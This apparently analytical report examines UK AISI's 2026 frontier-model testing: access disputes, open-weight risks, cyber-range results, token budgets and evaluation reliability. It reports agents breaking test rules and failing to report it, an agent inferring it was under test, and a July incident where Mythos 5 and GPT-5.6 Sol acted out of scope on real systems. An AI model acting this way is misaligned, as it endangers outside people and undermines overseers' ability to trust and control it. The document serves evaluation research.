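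The best evidence against that conclusion is that developers have changed their safeguards because of voluntary tests. In September 2025 Anthropic said that it had given government researchers access to systems at several stages of development, along with versions and security information that it kept from the public. The findings informed changes to its defences, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). So "only meaningful" is too strong. But this account comes from a company that benefits from appearing cooperative, and a company willing to repair a weak filter may not be willing to postpone a product, which costs much more.

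### The withholding of Claude Mythos 5.1

The complaint about access looked stronger after 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life-science work that it offered only to approved US organisations. UK AISI did not receive the model before launch. The Financial Times first reported this, and Kelly (2026) noted in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

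Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible". The Cabinet Office said UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", as Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Neither side disclosed whether British researchers would get the model later. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that some people in the UK feared Washington would become the only place where governments reviewed frontier models.

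On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request also covered models the companies had launched two days earlier, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

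The policy may not fully explain why Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1. UK AISI tested OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI rated "critical" for cyber risk, in the same week that Mythos 5.1 came out. It had also tested the previous model, Mythos 5, when that model, like Mythos 5.1, was available only to selected US organisations. Another possible reason is an incident in July, when Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in real software during one of the institute's tests (AISI, 2026). Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations afterwards. Ticong left open why the company had treated Mythos 5.1 differently.

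The White House reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again give UK AISI early access without going against the administration's wishes.

This episode supports the Ada Lovelace Institute's claim that voluntary access is fragile. But the institute's proposed remedy, a British law requiring approval before a model goes on sale in Britain, would not have covered a model that Anthropic offered only to American organisations. Nor would it have helped UK AISI deal with a foreign government that wanted to see the model first. UK AISI could have tested Claude Fable 5.1, a generally available version of the same underlying model, but this would have been a poor substitute because Fable 5.1 blocks much of the sensitive work that Mythos 5.1 allows.

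### Open weights

If a developer finds a dangerous ability in a closed model after release, it can add filters, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. It can do none of this for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Users can also train those copies further to remove refusals, and they have as long as they like to find better prompts and tools. The short access period and imperfect agents of the joint tests would therefore matter more if the developer planned to publish the weights. UK AISI treated managing the risks of open-weight models as an unsolved problem in an August 2025 post on current methods and open questions.

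In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Later in July the institute and CAISI published a preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

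If the gap between closed and open models holds, testing a closed model also gives defenders early warning. Once a closed model reaches a worrying level of hacking ability, they may have about half a year before anyone can download a comparable one. The estimate is rough because it covers only cyber tasks and two open models, and it may not apply to biology at all.

An open model can be unsafe to release even if it trails the frontier. In the Sonnet test, it was reasonable to check whether the new model could do much more than those already available, because Anthropic would keep control of it. An open model that only equals a closed one still gives attackers a copy that no company can monitor or switch off, so it is fairer to compare it with other open models.

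One possible safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on this method in open-weight protein models, which learn from biological data instead of ordinary text. It found that filtering was effective and selective, but might not last if someone trained the model further. A developer that tests only the filtered model could therefore underestimate what others will be able to do with it, and should test it again after trying to restore the missing knowledge.

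On the same day, the institute published a study of whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If agents can do this reliably, keeping a tool's weights private will offer less protection.

UK AISI's general position is that release decisions belong to the developer. It does not appear to have said that a test result should instead decide whether a developer releases a model's weights.

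## The 2026 cyber tests and how far a score can be trusted

On 1 December 2026 UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest cyber range in every run they completed. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent must carry out a long chain of steps to reach a goal. This one, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute had deliberately left a weak route for agents to find in earlier ranges, but Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

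GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. No human helped the agents. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

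### What Zero Energy measured

Staff switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, not what OpenAI's customers can get them to do. The network had automated security controls but no security team to notice an intruder and respond, so the test did not measure whether the models could stay hidden or keep their access on a live network. Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

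The institute also misconfigured the test, giving the agents more access to internal systems at the start than staff had intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The agents had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The result is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one. The institute plans to test the two separately in the next version of the range.

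GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which a model with a true success rate below 78% would do less than 5% of the time. But all the runs took place on the same network, so they show that the model is reliable there but not how often it would succeed on a different one.

The institute said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models, the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. A model meets this rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is relevant to the second condition. The agents had only a broad goal and found their own way through, which fits the definition well. It is more debatable whether the network counts as a hardened target, because nobody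 was defending it at the time.

Before this evidence was available, OpenAI had announced that Astra had reached the Critical level by 2 September (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*). It released GPT-6 Astra the next day (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). The institute began building its harder ranges after April and spent five months on Zero Energy, so it probably ran GPT-6 Astra on that range after the release.

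The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before deployment, from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026), four days after the test ended. OpenAI said it launched the model with tighter safeguards on high-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. The public learned of the test result two weeks after the release.

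### From April to November

In April 2026 the institute had reported a much weaker result for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. It tested the model on a range called The Last Ones, which involves a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025.

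| | The Last Ones (April) | Zero Energy (November for GPT-6.2 Astra) |
|---|---|---|
| Route for the attacker | Planted by the institute | None planted |
| Security | Weak | Many standard defences |
| Active defenders | None | None |
| Best result | 3 of 10 runs | 12 of 12 runs |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concludes only that the model could attack small, vulnerable networks once it had access to them. The institute could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The range had no active defenders, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and planned new ones with monitoring and live incident response. Zero Energy had stronger defences but no live responders.

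Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, so its failure was not evidence that it lacked skill with industrial equipment. A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones is weak evidence of progress alone, because two models that each had a 45% chance of success would differ by three or more successes in 10 attempts about a quarter of the time. The success on Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, is better evidence.

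Zero Energy has the opposite problem. Both Astra models scored 100%, so the range can separate them only by time and cost, and it cannot measure how far a later model surpasses them. The institute had expected the range to stay difficult for much longer.

### How the token budget changes the score

Evaluators usually stop an agent that has not finished its task once it reaches a limit on tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In July 2026 the institute published evidence that this limit greatly affects the score. An agent with more tokens can work longer on a single attempt, exploring and correcting mistakes, or make several separate attempts.

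About 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks could be solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million. Larger budgets also raised scores on software engineering, mathematics and academic questions, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. They did not help on a set of healthcare questions, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The institute thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to test it.

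A small budget does the most damage to scores on long tasks. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, the institute compared how long a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. The relationship was roughly

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

so doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens needed by between 1.6 and 2. An hour of human work takes an agent millions of tokens, and a week of work takes billions. With a low limit, an evaluator cuts off the longest tasks first and may mistake a lack of tokens for a lack of ability.

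The institute summarises a model's hacking ability as an 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. If tokens had been the only constraint, a limit 20 times as high should have extended the horizon at least 20-fold, but it grew only about sevenfold.

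Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model whose horizon reaches eight hours, an invented threshold. One evaluator gives a leading model 2.5 million tokens per task, estimates a horizon of 2 hours, and reports that the model is well below the threshold. Another gives the same model the same tasks with 50 million tokens each, estimates 14 hours, and reports that it is well above. Neither evaluator has made a mistake, because the estimated horizon depends on the token budget. If the horizon rises steadily between those two points on logarithmic scales, the model crosses the threshold at about 21 million tokens per task.

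A developer that relied on the smaller budget would also find out roughly nine months late that models had crossed 8 hours. With that budget, the institute had estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, and going from 2 hours to 8 takes two doublings. For models released over the past year, the larger budget also made progress look faster, with a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

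A capability threshold therefore needs to include a budget, which should depend on what the feared attacker could afford. GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168, which a single criminal could afford. As tokens become cheaper, an attacker can also get more out of the same model for the same money.

The institute now tests leading models at several budgets, with very large budgets for the hardest tasks, and reports how their success changes with the budget. It is trying to define the smallest budget that gives an informative result by checking whether larger budgets still let a model solve harder tasks. It is also developing ways to forecast the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones, and in 2026 it released a tool, optstop, that ends testing on a task once the estimate is precise or stable enough. These changes make a failure less ambiguous, but some ambiguity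 remains. The institute acknowledged that even GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

### Scores that overstate ability

Small budgets make models look weaker than they are, but scores can also be too high when an agent breaks the rules. If the agent reaches the goal by a prohibited route, an automatic scorer may record a success even though the agent never showed the skill being tested.

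In July 2026 the institute examined five models on its cyber tasks, and all of them sometimes tried to break the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). If every attempt detected in GPT-5.6 Sol's runs had succeeded and counted as a pass, the model's score would have risen by at most 12.6 percentage points. More capable models did not break the rules more often. The institute concluded that the rate depended heavily on how developers trained each model.

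The institute used a language model to search the run records for rule-breaking, and it treats the resulting rates as minimums because the model can miss cases. Asking the tested models was not a reliable check, since they did not consistently report what they had done. Their written reasoning often omitted the rule-breaking, so reading it was not enough either.

Staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing results. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that, as far as the institute knows, rule-breaking has not inflated any score it has published. This is reassuring about the cases reviewers can recognise, but a more capable model may find shortcuts they miss. Reading transcripts also takes time that an evaluator may not have before a release. Rule-breaking did significantly affect METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

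Sandbagging, or failing on purpose, would lower a model's score. To sandbag only in tests, a model would have to recognise when it was being tested. In April 2026 the institute ran an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes, and the agent worked out the organisation's name despite measures to hide it. The exercise removed one reason for thinking that models could not sandbag, though it did not show that any model had done so.

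### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test. They stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. The institute had made 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents had gone outside the permitted scope and acted on real systems or people. Nine involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found no resulting harm.

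That is 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%, but this figure is a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some agents used what earlier runs had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, which violates an assumption of the usual formulas for uncertainty.

Several of the conditions were the institute's own choices or errors. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would, and it had switched off the developers' cyber filters. It had no live monitoring designed for the test, so general security monitoring detected the activity afterwards. Some task prompts were misconfigured, which led agents to conclude that they could not solve the task within its limits. OpenAI noted that staff had not told the agents which uses of the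 internet were allowed.

Some agents went out of scope even with correct instructions, so the misconfiguration does not fully explain what happened. The institute admitted in its *Incident Report* that it had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

The institute has since begun to add finer network controls to its ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action during a test. Staff must now justify internet access each time, and the institute is adding checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It also began an audit of past tests and planned an independent review with METR. Internet access was off throughout the Zero Energy test. Turning it off makes a test safer but removes tools that a real attacker would have, so the score may understate what the model could do with them.

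The set-up error in Zero Energy shows that configuration is still a weak point. In July, some agents faced tasks that seemed impossible, which can provoke rule-breaking and lower the scores agents earn honestly. In the later test, agents started with too much access, which can raise scores.

Measurements of a model's tendency to exceed its limits have proved just as sensitive to the design of the test. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go out of scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra 0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In September UK AISI ran different simulations and found unsanctioned activity in 29.2% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, a higher rate than it found for earlier OpenAI models (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The two tests rank the newer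 model differently against earlier ones, so a developer that had run only one of them could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether it was better behaved.

### Better methods and the faults they leave

The institute has also improved its methods, publishing a structured protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025. If evaluators try prompts, tools and settings informally, nobody can tell whether a higher score came from a better technique or from chance. A protocol makes the comparison more rigorous, but it cannot rule out that an untried technique would do better. More than a year later, the institute still described the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

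HiBayES, a statistical method that the institute released in May 2025, deals with the structure of test data. Agents usually make several attempts at each task, and tasks fall into groups, so the attempts are not equally informative. If a model makes R attempts at each of T similar tasks, the uncertainty in its average score has two parts:

variance of the average = σ²_task / T + σ²_run / (T × R)

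The first part comes from differences between tasks and the second from luck in individual attempts. More attempts reduce only the second. Zero Energy is one task with 12 attempts (T = 1, R = 12), so 12 successes there do not establish how the model would do on other networks. HiBayES estimates both kinds of variation together and reports the resulting uncertainty, which prevents evaluators from treating many attempts at a few tasks as broad evidence. It cannot correct an error that affects every run, such as too small a budget or too much initial access.

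Such errors are easier to find in transcripts. In October 2025 the AI Security Institute published results from an early case study in transcript analysis. A score shows only that an agent failed, while the transcript may show that it refused the task, could not use a tool or ran out of tokens. The transcript can also show that an agent succeeded by breaking the rules. But people cannot closely read thousands of long transcripts, so they need language models to do much of the searching, and those models also make mistakes. In October 2026 the institute released another tool, Transect, which helps evaluators check their interpretation against the transcript, although a transcript does not include reasoning that the model never wrote down.

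Comparisons between institutes depend on agreement about methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public institutes, published a statement on points of consensus and open questions in February 2026. In July, after a meeting in Seoul, it published the guidance for outside evaluators described earlier. Using the same methods should make it easier to tell whether two institutes disagree about a model or merely tested it differently, which was a problem in the 2024 joint tests. But it can also lead every institute to make the same error. If they all stopped their agents at 2.5 million tokens, for example, they might agree on a horizon of 2 hours for a model that could manage 14.
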